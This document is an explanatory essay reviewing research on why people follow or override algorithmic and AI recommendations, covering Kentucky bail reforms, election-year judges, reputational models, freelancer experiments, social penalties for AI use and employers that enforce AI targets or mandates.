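### Who fears blame for what?

In several professions, people may be blamed more for a bad outcome if they departed from a recommendation. To avoid liability for malpractice, a doctor has to show that she followed accepted practice, and McLaughlin and Spiess expect departures from an algorithm's advice to attract more scrutiny when a patient is harmed. A hiring manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the pre-employment test was favourable. People who evaluate judges are supposed to assess their reasoning and ignore how cases turned out, but they know the outcomes and may find that hard to do.

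These examples mostly concern a risk taken against cautious advice. The model also includes a cost Δ_I for playing safe against advice to take a risk, but this is probably smaller. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer, but she is unlikely to be sued, and wrongly rejecting a job applicant, like wrongly refusing a borrower, is a mistake that goes unseen. Blame should therefore make people follow cautious recommendations more closely than bold ones. Researchers have used mock jurors to test whether outsiders really blame overrides more.

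A cut-off of 12.5% would not prove that judges feared blame. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, has the same effect if people treat the recommended action as their starting point. With the costs above, a judge who weighed losses about 2.3 times as heavily as gains would also have a cut-off of 12.5%, even if nobody learned her decision. A judge who did not fear blame but counted the nuisance of each override as a cost of 0.5 would have the same cut-off.

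A person who feared blame would override a recommendation she was certain was wrong, since she would expect no mistake and hence no blame. But a person who disliked the chore of overriding would still follow a recommendation she was certain was wrong if the chore were unpleasant enough.

Experiments suggest that people follow recommendations too closely even where blame is unlikely to be the reason. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Banker and Khetani (2019), who found that algorithmic advice led people to choose plainly inferior options. They also cite Green and Chen (2019) and Fogliato and co-authors (2022), who found that people followed advice more when they saw it at the start than when they first gave a provisional judgement. The order should barely affect how much blame they would face, so this looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees.

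### Kentucky's new recommendations

In June 2011 Kentucky began giving its bail judges recommendations based on predictions the judges already had. Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, interviews the defendant and fills in a checklist. In 2011 it had 12 yes-or-no questions and a maximum score of 24. For example, a pending case added 7 points and lacking a verified means of support added 1. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer described the case to a judge over the phone and could mention the risk level but not the score. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Albright calls the decision lenient if it requires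 no money.

After the number of prisoners had grown sharply, a law was passed that recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It took effect on 8 June 2011. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the scores. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The recommendation differed greatly from what judges had been doing, since about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but only 32% of cases had received lenient bail before the law.

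If recommendations matter only because they contain predictions, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, since judges could already learn the risk levels. If recommendations also reduce the harm a mistake does to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In the earlier numerical example, suppose a recommendation to release cut the personal harm from misconduct from 3 to 1. The judge would then release defendants with a risk of up to 50%, instead of 25%. Fear of blame can therefore make her harsher after a recommendation to detain and more lenient after a recommendation to release.

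### Two ways of measuring the effect

Albright's data run from March 2011 to June 2013 and include about 131,000 cases according to the paper's text, or 142,466 according to its main results table. They exclude offences for which a change in the law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the change would have altered the mix of defendants who reached the judges.

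One of the two comparisons, called difference-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a control group, because anything else that made judges more lenient in June 2011 should have affected them too. After the law, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. The rate had been 31%, so this was an increase of about 50%. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13, by 10 to 20 points.

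The other comparison, called difference-in-discontinuities, covers only defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 received a recommendation of lenient bail. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because defendants above the cut-off also carried the label "high risk" and were more likely to have a felony conviction. These differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

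In both comparisons, some of the increase in leniency might come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. Before the law, pretrial officers and judges could leave it out of the phone call, but afterwards they had to discuss it.

Albright estimates how often this happened from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Cut-off | What changes at the cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
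|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | Label, criminal record and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low to moderate risk | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the lower cut-off, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it. If the label affected all judges equally, they had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Judges who started using the label in the other 20% could then explain part of the 6.2 points at the upper cut-off. The label's full effect there was at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), so this new use could explain at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore increased lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%, among these marginal cases.

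This range is uncertain because Albright has less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points is not statistically significant. The 80% could therefore be quite inaccurate. The range also assumes that judges had used the risk level equally often at both cut-offs.

A further test does not depend on that figure. Albright looked at people charged only with misdemeanours who scored 0, meaning they had no risk factors. They made up 7% of cases. A judge could tell from a short phone call that such a person was low risk, so she would have learned almost nothing from the label. Lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Together with the sudden change in June 2011, this is strong evidence that the recommendation affected decisions in its own right.

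### Was it reputational cover?

Albright says only that the results are consistent with the idea that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. The study measures what judges decided and has no direct evidence of what they feared. At least three other explanations fit the results.

Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation. Saying "flight risk" was easy, but it added a step to a call that lasted a few minutes, and some judges may not have had a reason they were willing to say aloud.

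The recommendation also came from the state legislature, so a judge might follow it for reasons other than fear for her reputation. She might think elected lawmakers should decide how much risk the public accepts, or she might take the recommendation as an instruction.

Lastly, the recommendation may have contained information about risk after all. The risk levels ranked defendants without giving probabilities, so a judge might not have known whether "moderate" meant a 10% or a 40% chance of misconduct. A law that recommended lenient bail for this group could have persuaded her that the risk was lower than she had thought. This explanation is less plausible for defendants with no risk factors. But a judge also has the least reason to worry about these defendants, so it is a little surprising that fear of blame would matter as much in their cases as in those of riskier defendants.

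The direct evidence for reputational cover is a handful of anecdotes that Albright collected from news reports. In New York, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. This suggests that judges like to have something else to blame, though a law that compels a decision gives more cover than a recommendation does. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about a system that flags patients as high risk, wondered how anyone could "just" let such a patient go. The Milwaukee and school examples concern the penalty for going against cautious advice, whereas Kentucky's recommendations were lenient.

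Albright also suggests that bail judges may be protecting themselves, and not just overreacting, when they become harsher after a violent crime in an unrelated case. If such a crime makes the public watch lenient judges more closely, detaining more people could be a sensible response.

Other studies also find that recommendations affect decisions but have difficulty showing why. Albright reports that Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines that officials had miscalculated. Judges gave different sentences when the recommended sentence was mistakenly too high or too low. Because the mistakes had nothing to do with the offender, this is good evidence that the recommendation itself had an effect, but the judges may just have trusted the calculation rather than feared blame.

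US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which decides whether to detain people facing deportation, provides a test in the opposite direction. Hausman (2024) found that ICE's release rate fell by 50% after its system stopped recommending release. Officers may have lost reputational cover, since they could no longer say that the system had advised release. But as Albright points out, ICE's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so the fall could also reflect what officers were told about risk. This makes the ICE result weaker evidence than Kentucky's, although the effects are similar in size.

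### Judges before an election

A better test of whether people fear blame would keep the recommendations the same and vary how much blame people face. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, came close by studying bail judges before and after competitive partisan elections.

Angelova and colleagues used data on 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants anyway. They compared the 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with the 38 who did not, in each quarter before and after the election, so that anything affecting the whole court would cancel out. The two groups saw similar defendants. In both, 43% of cases involved a felony charge and the algorithm recommended detention equally often.

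Just before the election, judges who had to face the voters became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Concern about how their decisions would look to voters explains this timing much better than loss aversion, the trouble of overriding, or what the judges had learned from the algorithm. Neither loss aversion nor the trouble of overriding should depend on the date of an election, and the algorithm would have been as informative in the month after the election as in the month before.

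However, the study does not show that judges were afraid specifically of contradicting the algorithm. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, whether or not an algorithm advised against the release. A judge who wanted to look tough would start by detaining the people with the longest records, who are largely the people an algorithm would recommend detaining. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to compare the effect of elections on judges in courts that use the algorithm and in courts that don't. The judges also answered to voters, and an employee who answers to a manager may behave differently.

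The additional detentions had little effect on pretrial misconduct. This is somewhat surprising, because Angelova and colleagues found in their earlier study that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so fewer overrides might have helped. The change may have been too brief, and among too few judges, for an improvement to show up. The researchers conclude that public scrutiny, at least from elections of this kind, will not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

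## Does relying on AI make a person look less able?

Bail judges followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely when voters were watching them. A loan officer whose head of lending is watching might instead depart from an algorithm's recommendations, to show that the bank needs her. Weitzner showed that worry about seeming unnecessary can lead a rational person to reject advice she knows is better than her own judgement.

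### Why efficient use breaks down

In Weitzner's model, a worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur, such as whether his firm's cash flow will rise or fall. Before forecasting, he gets a private hint, and both he and his manager see an algorithm's forecast. Both later learn the outcome. Skilled workers' hints are more accurate than the algorithm, and unskilled workers' hints are less accurate. Each worker knows whether he is skilled, but his manager has to infer it from his forecasts. The manager wants accurate forecasts, while the worker wants to seem skilled because his future pay depends on it.

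In the herding model, disagreeing counted against a person. In this model, the worker knows his own skill and his mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's, so disagreeing with it can show confidence that only a skilled worker has good reason to have.

An example with invented figures illustrates Weitzner's formulas. Suppose half of workers are skilled. Unskilled workers' hints are right 60% of the time, the algorithm is right 70% of the time, and skilled workers' hints are right 80% of the time. The firm would do best if skilled workers followed their own hints and unskilled workers followed the algorithm. On average, 75% of forecasts would then be right.

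But if everyone behaved like this, only skilled workers would override the algorithm. A manager who saw an override would be certain the worker was skilled, even if the forecast turned out wrong. If the worker followed the algorithm, the manager would put the chance that he was skilled at 44% after a correct forecast and 17% after a mistake. Every unskilled worker would therefore override the algorithm too, so this behaviour could not last.

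Unskilled workers won't always follow their own hints either. If they did, an override would no longer be a sign of skill, and the manager would judge workers only by whether they were right. When an unskilled worker's hint contradicts the algorithm, the hint has only a 39% chance of being right, so he would look better on average if he followed the algorithm.

The stable outcome lies between these extremes. Skilled workers always follow their own hints, and unskilled workers override the algorithm in a share q of the cases where they disagree with it. The table shows the probability the manager then assigns to a worker being skilled.

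| Worker's forecast | Result | Chance that he is skilled | When q is 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the algorithm's | Right | 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6q) | 60% |
| Differs from the algorithm's | Wrong | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4q) | 36% |
| Same as the algorithm's | Right | 0.8 ÷ (1.8 − 0.4q) | 55% |
| Same as the algorithm's | Wrong | 0.2 ÷ (1.2 − 0.6q) | 30% |

In the first row, for example, a skilled worker's hint is right with probability 0.8, and an unskilled worker's is right with probability 0.6, but he acts on it only with probability q. The value of q settles where an unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm expects the same reputation whatever he does:

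- if he overrides: 0.39 × 60% + 0.61 × 36% = 45%
- if he follows: 0.61 × 55% + 0.39 × 30% = 45%

Unskilled workers therefore override the algorithm in about 89% of disagreements. Forecasts are 70.6% accurate on average, compared with 70% for either the algorithm or the workers alone and 75% if workers used the algorithm efficiently.

In the herding model, being wrong alone ruined a manager's reputation. Here, a worker who is wrong alone looks better (36%) than one who makes the same mistake along with the algorithm (30%), because his manager gives him some credit for daring to disagree.

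### Better algorithms and possible remedies

Unskilled workers override an algorithm less often when it is more accurate, for two reasons. Their overrides are more likely to be wrong, and overriding is a weaker sign of skill because skilled workers also disagree with the algorithm less. If the algorithm in the example were 75% accurate, unskilled workers would override it in about 83% of disagreements. The average forecast would be only 71% accurate, so the firm would do better to use the algorithm alone. In a similar example from Weitzner, forecasts are 58.5% accurate and the algorithm alone is 60% accurate. Firms might respond by replacing people whose judgement could have been useful, or by not buying the algorithm.

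The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A firm could hide the algorithm's forecasts from the manager, who would then have nothing to compare the worker's forecasts with. But the people who maintain the algorithm usually need to see its forecasts, and the firm would be tempted to look at them to find out who is skilled. The firm could instead make workers commit to a forecast before they see the algorithm's, but then they couldn't use the algorithm's forecast to improve their own. A fixed long-term wage would remove the worker's motive to look skilled, though it might attract mainly unskilled applicants.

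Weitzner expects the problem to be small where decisions are frequent, because the manager soon learns from the results who is skilled. The model fits a treasurer who forecasts cash flow every quarter better than it fits a clerk who checks hundreds of invoices a day.

### Freelancers who knew that someone was watching

The model could explain why most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the judges may simply have made mistakes. A better test would change only what a person's evaluator can see. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports a field experiment of this kind from July 2025, with 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work.

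Almog hired the freelancers for 10 dollars. Each of them looked at 50 blurred images and sorted each image into one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. They then saw an image-recognition system's answer and, if it differed from theirs, could keep their own or switch. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time but sometimes got images wrong that people find easy.

Almog also gave them a reason to make a good impression by promising to invite 30% of them to repeat the job at double the pay, based on scores from a human resources specialist. He told one group that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. He told a second group that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. He told a third group the same as the second, but added that the specialist had been assured that these workers were carefully screened and had a good track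 record. Everyone knew that the specialist had instructions to score them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same job with the same AI.

The second and third groups behaved almost identically, so the table combines them.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| The same, counting only images on which they disagreed | 64% | 56% |
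| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

When the specialist could see their switches, workers relied on the AI less and made more mistakes, even though the specialist could see the mistakes too. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but the small difference in accuracy could easily be chance. They also became no better at telling which recommendations to reject. Almog took the data from the workers whose switches the specialist couldn't see and cancelled 14% of those switches at random. This reduced their average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers gained when their switches were visible.

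Switching fell by 4.6 points with the assurances and 4.0 points without them, a difference well within the range of chance. If workers feared that the specialist knew too little about them, the assurances should have made the drop smaller. Some workers said the assurances raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. The assurances may also have addressed the wrong worry, since a good record on Upwork is weak evidence that someone can tell when an AI is wrong.

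To find out what workers thought their use of AI would reveal, Almog let them choose a compliment for the public feedback on their profiles. In the first group, 12% chose a sentence about confidence in their own judgement, while most chose one about effort. In the other groups, who expected the feedback to mention whether they had used the AI more than average, 26% chose confidence. Almog had just reminded these workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have prompted some of the difference. But the pattern was similar in a later questionnaire, where returning workers rated confidence as the least important of three traits to show employers in general and the most important in work with AI.

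### Workers as evaluators

The workers' fears were realistic, at least if other people judged as they did. Almog asked 93 returning workers, all from the groups whose switching had been visible, to score 20 real profiles of fellow workers. Each profile showed how accurate the person had been and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Each evaluator would then be paired with one of the people they scored, most likely someone they had scored highly, and would earn 25 cents for every correct answer that person gave in the second job.

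An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's score by 1 point on average, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The effect of switching was statistically significant for 70 of the evaluators, 69 of whom penalised it. The penalty is hard to justify, because the person would have the same AI in the second job and the profile already showed how accurate he was with its help.

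The experiment supports Weitzner's central idea that people reject good advice when an evaluator can see whether they took it. It fits some details of Weitzner's account less well. The effect stayed steady over the 50 images, and no worker's first answers were more accurate than the AI's, so nobody was skilled in Weitzner's sense and the others had nobody to imitate. Skill in this job may instead have meant knowing which of the AI's answers to reject, since a quarter of the first group did beat the AI when they had its help.

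### Embarrassment without a career at stake

Career concerns may not be necessary. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) used the same task with 220 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each earned $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would compare their use of the AI with other people's.

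The participants who expected the comparison switched to the AI's answer on 39.5% of images, compared with 44% for the others, even though the researcher could not offer them a better job or affect their pay. Their accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. They gave up some of their expected bonus to avoid a stranger seeing them as dependent on the AI. Before the call, 42 of them said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 in the other group.

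The effect was about as large as on Upwork, which suggests that embarrassment could explain much of the Upwork result too. The two experiments used different people and different ways of being watched, so subtracting one effect from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of career concerns. The distinction matters for employers because a secure job would remove a worker's career concerns but might not remove her embarrassment.

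In the video-call experiment, only participants who were not white noticeably reduced their use of AI. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and the larger Upwork experiment showed no such difference between ethnic groups, so it may well be due to chance.

### What colleagues think of people who use AI

Few people associate a dull task like sorting images with talent, but researchers have also studied how people judge the use of AI in professional work, often with language models rather than systems that recommend one action. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with 4,439 people in total. Participants expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and evaluators did think less of people who used it.

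*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster on the research, reports that evaluators rated employees who had help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who had help from another source or no help, so the penalty wasn't just for needing help. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. The poster reports this only for non-users, so the penalty may depend on who does the hiring.

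Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians rated physicians who used generative AI as much less skilled. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 practising clinicians each read one of three short descriptions of a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

| Physician's use of generative AI | Average rating of clinical skill |
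|---|---|
| None | 5.93 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.79 |

The same clinicians agreed, on average, that generative AI was useful for improving accuracy, but they marked down both the physician who made it her main tool and the one who only used it to check her own decision. They might reasonably have doubted the first, since a brief description gave them no evidence that she could do without it. But many hospitals would presumably want to encourage the second physician's habit. The Upwork freelancers also formed their own view before they saw the AI's output, and their peers still penalised them for changing their minds.

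Evaluators who see only a description of someone's work may judge its quality partly by whether AI was used, which they might not do if they could see the work itself. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, addressed this by showing all reviewers the same code. Reviewers who believed that an engineer had written it with AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was greater for women and older workers. This penalty is smaller than the one in the physician study, but the two studies covered different professions and used different scales.

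People also looked down on users of computer advice before generative AI existed. Weitzner cites Shaffer and co-authors (2013), who found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. These studies measure first impressions of strangers, and a manager who has worked with someone for years may judge them differently. Still, the studies suggest that an individual can have good reason to hide their use of AI. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, the penalty can lead employees to hide it.

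### Could it help to hide the AI's reasons?

If people reject good advice to protect their reputations, an organisation might want to change how the AI presents its advice. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, argue that people can sometimes make better decisions when the AI gives no reasons. They distinguish two causes of disagreement between a person and an AI. In an attention difference, the AI has used information that the person missed. In a comprehension difference, both have the same evidence but interpret it differently.

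A radiologist may think a scan is clear when an AI recommends treating the patient for cancer. She can change her mind without much embarrassment if the AI points out a shadow she overlooked. But if the recommendation is based on a shadow she had already seen and judged to be a harmless scar, changing her mind means admitting that the AI reads scans better than she does.

A highly skilled radiologist who disagrees with the AI about the scar would stick to her own reading, because she knows that she interprets scans well. An unskilled colleague would reveal his lack of skill by deferring to the AI, so he sticks to his own reading too, even though the AI interprets scans better than he does. The same problem arises in Weitzner's model, but here it arises only when everyone can see what the disagreement is about.

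Now suppose that the AI gives no reasons. The skilled radiologist has to consider that she may have missed something. In an invented example, 60% of such disagreements are attention differences, in which she would be certain of cancer if she saw what the AI had seen. The other 40% are comprehension differences, in which she would put the chance of cancer at 10%. Without reasons, her estimate is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 10% = 64%

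Cancer is more likely than not, so the skilled radiologist follows the AI. Because skilled radiologists now follow it, an unskilled one can do the same without revealing his lack of skill.

Hiding the reasons also makes skilled radiologists' decisions worse. In comprehension differences, a skilled radiologist is right 90% of the time if she holds firm but only 10% of the time if she follows the AI. Suppose the AI is right in 60% of its comprehension differences with unskilled radiologists, so that following it raises their accuracy from 40% to 60%. Each unskilled radiologist then gains 20 percentage points in these cases and each skilled one loses 80, so hiding the reasons improves decisions overall only if more than four in five radiologists are unskilled. Less extreme figures would give a less extreme threshold, but the hospital would still be making some of its best radiologists' decisions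 worse to improve those of the others.

Reasons can also be useful when the radiologist and the AI agree. Both might classify a scan as clear, even though the AI detected a shadow that she overlooked and classed it as unimportant. Seeing the AI's reasons might help her realise that the shadow mattered. Li and colleagues accept that hiding the reasons lowers accuracy when people care only about being right, although it may also push some of them to gather more evidence themselves.

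The argument also depends on the kind of mistakes the radiologist and the AI make. In the main model, they sometimes miss a warning sign but never see one that isn't there. If they instead saw false signs but never missed real ones, hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive.

Li and colleagues cite two studies that are consistent with parts of the theory. Lebovitz and co-authors (2022) found that radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, where interpretation matters more. Clement and co-authors (2024) found that people followed recommendations about anti-rejection drugs more closely when they saw no explanations. The fashion company's employees also followed the opaque model more than the simple rule. None of these results shows that people were protecting their reputations, or that hiding explanations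 improved decisions because of that motive.

### When does looking able matter more than avoiding blame?

The same loan officer might follow the system to avoid blame and override it to look capable. Nobody has tested both motives in a single workplace, but the models and experiments suggest when each is likely to be stronger.

How relying on AI looks depends a lot on whether observers see a person's whole record or a single case. The Upwork specialist saw how often each worker had switched answers over 50 images, which draws attention to how much the worker depends on the AI, and a mistake meant only that someone had called a bear a dog. But after a man on bail commits a murder, reporters look at one file and ask why the judge ignored the warning in it. Similarly, a loan officer has more reason to show independence if her manager reviews monthly statistics than if her manager reads only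 the files of borrowers who defaulted. If nobody else can see the AI's recommendation, she can't cite it in her defence or get credit for overriding it.

The value of an override as a sign of skill also depends on whether the outcome becomes known. In Weitzner's model it becomes known whatever the worker forecasts, as it does with cash flow, so a worker who overrides the algorithm risks being shown wrong. If outcomes never became known, unskilled workers could override the algorithm as freely as skilled ones, and a sensible manager would learn nothing from an override.

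Lending and bail lie between these cases, because only the risky decision has an outcome that others can observe. If the system recommends approving the baker and the officer refuses him, she shows independence and nobody can prove her wrong. If it recommends refusal and she approves him, a default would show that she was wrong. So people who want both to look able and to avoid blame should tend to override risky recommendations and follow cautious ones. This prediction extends the models of Weitzner and of McLaughlin and Spiess, but neither paper tests it.

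How a person looks when they rely on AI also depends on how good observers think the AI is. In Weitzner's model, people override the algorithm to look able only because some workers are better than it and others are worse. If everyone believed that it beat every worker, an override would look like a mistake, as in the herding model. Fear of blame should therefore matter more as systems improve, but the Upwork experiment is a reason for caution about this prediction. Workers there marked each other down for using the AI, even though it was more accurate than every worker's first answers and they knew how accurate it was.

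Attitudes may also change as AI becomes an ordinary part of work. *Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on how people respond to colleagues' work with AI, argues that observers learn less about a person from the mere fact that she uses AI once the tools are standard practice, and that they also respond to what she produces with it. Where an employer rewards the use of AI, a low rate of reliance could become more embarrassing than a high one.

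## Do employers penalise people who depart from AI or decline to use it?

Many employers now reward people for using AI, and at least one has reportedly punished people for departing from a system's predictions. These practices create different pressures. If a bank counts a loan officer's overrides, she is under pressure to agree with particular recommendations. Counting how often she logs in to the bank's AI tools puts her under pressure to use AI, but she can log in regularly and still ignore the recommendations.

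### A target for agreement

The clearest case of pressure to agree comes from American health insurance. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought, manages nursing home care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health scheme for older people. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million patients. It then predicts what care the patient will need and when he will be ready to leave, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023).

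The company naviHealth reportedly told its case managers to keep patients' stays close to the predicted discharge dates, which turned a prediction into something close to an AI recommendation. The news site STAT obtained company documents that set the permitted gap at 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and 1% in 2023, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

These margins are small. Ross and Herman, who reported the story for STAT, describe a patient named Walter whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure two days before the company denied payment. For a stay of that length, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT's account of its investigation, calls the 1% an overall target, so it may have applied to the average across patients. Even then, a case manager with 20 patients like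 Walter would have had 3.3 days to spare in total. If one patient needed another week, the manager would have missed the target unless others left earlier than predicted.

STAT reported that case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, said naviHealth fired her both for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork. A lawsuit by patients' families alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections, regardless of what patients needed. But the complaint draws on STAT's reporting, so it adds little independent evidence.

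UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. This responds to the allegation about patients but not the one about staff. Both accounts could be partly true if doctors formally applied Medicare's criteria while case managers worked to a target.

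This pressure is harsher than the fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where that fear never stops a judge from overriding a recommendation she is certain is wrong. If the allegations are right, naviHealth penalised case managers simply for departing from the recommendation, and being certain that a patient needed more time would not have protected them.

The families filed their case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. In February 2025 the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it built the tool and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. By autumn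 2026 the court had not decided whether the case could cover all affected patients. This chronology comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

No court has found the allegations true. The surviving claims concern what UnitedHealth promised its members, so a verdict for the families might not settle whether naviHealth punished its staff.

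The widely repeated "90% error rate" also comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed against these denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. The low appeal rate may matter more for staff, because a case manager who follows a bad prediction will rarely hear about it again, but her manager can see at once if she misses her target.

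### When an override needs a reason or a signature

Organisations can discourage overrides without setting a target. Kentucky's bail judges had to give a reason for each override. Hospital prescribing systems often ask doctors for a reason before they dismiss a serious warning about a drug. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff need a supervisor's approval to close a report without investigating it if the screening tool gives it one of the highest scores.

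Rules like these add work and leave a record, but they don't necessarily make an override riskier for a person's career. Suppose the loan officer needs her head of lending to sign off the baker's loan. If the baker defaults, she can point out that her manager agreed with her, which gives her reputation some of the protection it would have had if she had followed the system. She might therefore override it more readily in cases she feels strongly about, and less readily in cases that don't seem worth a conversation. But if the head of lending sees each request as a sign of poor judgement, the rule will discourage overrides in both kinds of case.

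A rule can also automatically penalise a worker for departing from AI. Enriquez (2026), in *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, recalls an Amazon driver who in 2019 received a delivery route with no way in and no way out. He asked his colleagues whether he should ignore the route and deliver the package, which would put a citation on his file, or drive in circles for five hours. Other drivers posted nearly a hundred similar problems over the following week. The posts are good evidence of what drivers thought would happen to them, but Enriquez doesn't report how a citation affected anyone's pay or job.

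### Employers that count AI use

Pressure to use AI at all is easier to document, because some employers have put it in writing. In mid-2025 Julia Liuson, who runs the Microsoft division responsible for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, told staff in a memo that using AI was "no longer optional". She urged managers to consider AI use when evaluating staff, according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad, wait until AI mandates start*.

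Similar reports about other large companies followed in February 2026. The main sources are a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*, and coverage of a leaked Accenture email in Fortune (2026) and HRD's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions*. Meta gave its side in IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026).

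| Employer | Reported practice | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Requires "regular adoption" of AI for promotion to leadership, and tracks some senior staff's weekly log-ins | Excludes staff in 12 European countries |
| Google | Counts AI use in some software engineers' performance reviews | Managers may do this but don't have to |
| Meta | Takes AI use into account in reviews, and can count the lines of code an engineer wrote with AI | Says it judges the impact of the tools, not how much people use them |
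| Amazon Web Services | Shows managers how much each engineer uses AI, which they consider when promoting people | Does not count AI use in performance reviews |
| Microsoft | Has managers ask about AI use in performance discussions | Expects staff to put numbers on how they use it |
| Salesforce | Tracks employees' AI fluency on an internal dashboard | Sets no specific target for a strong review |

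Some of this evidence comes from leaked documents and unnamed insiders. The companies mostly accept that they measure AI use, and any disagreement with the reports is over how much the measurements matter. Smaller firms can be blunter. Seth Besmertnik, who runs Conductor, a 300-person marketing company, told the Journal that he gives every employee an AI competency score from one to five and won't consider applicants who lack AI skills.

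It is harder to say how common such policies are. A September 2025 survey by AI Resume Builder found that 58% of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use AI, but a company can require AI use without penalising people who don't comply. In an October 2025 survey by Section, an AI consulting firm, 42% of technology workers said their manager expected them to use AI in daily work, up from 32% eight months earlier.

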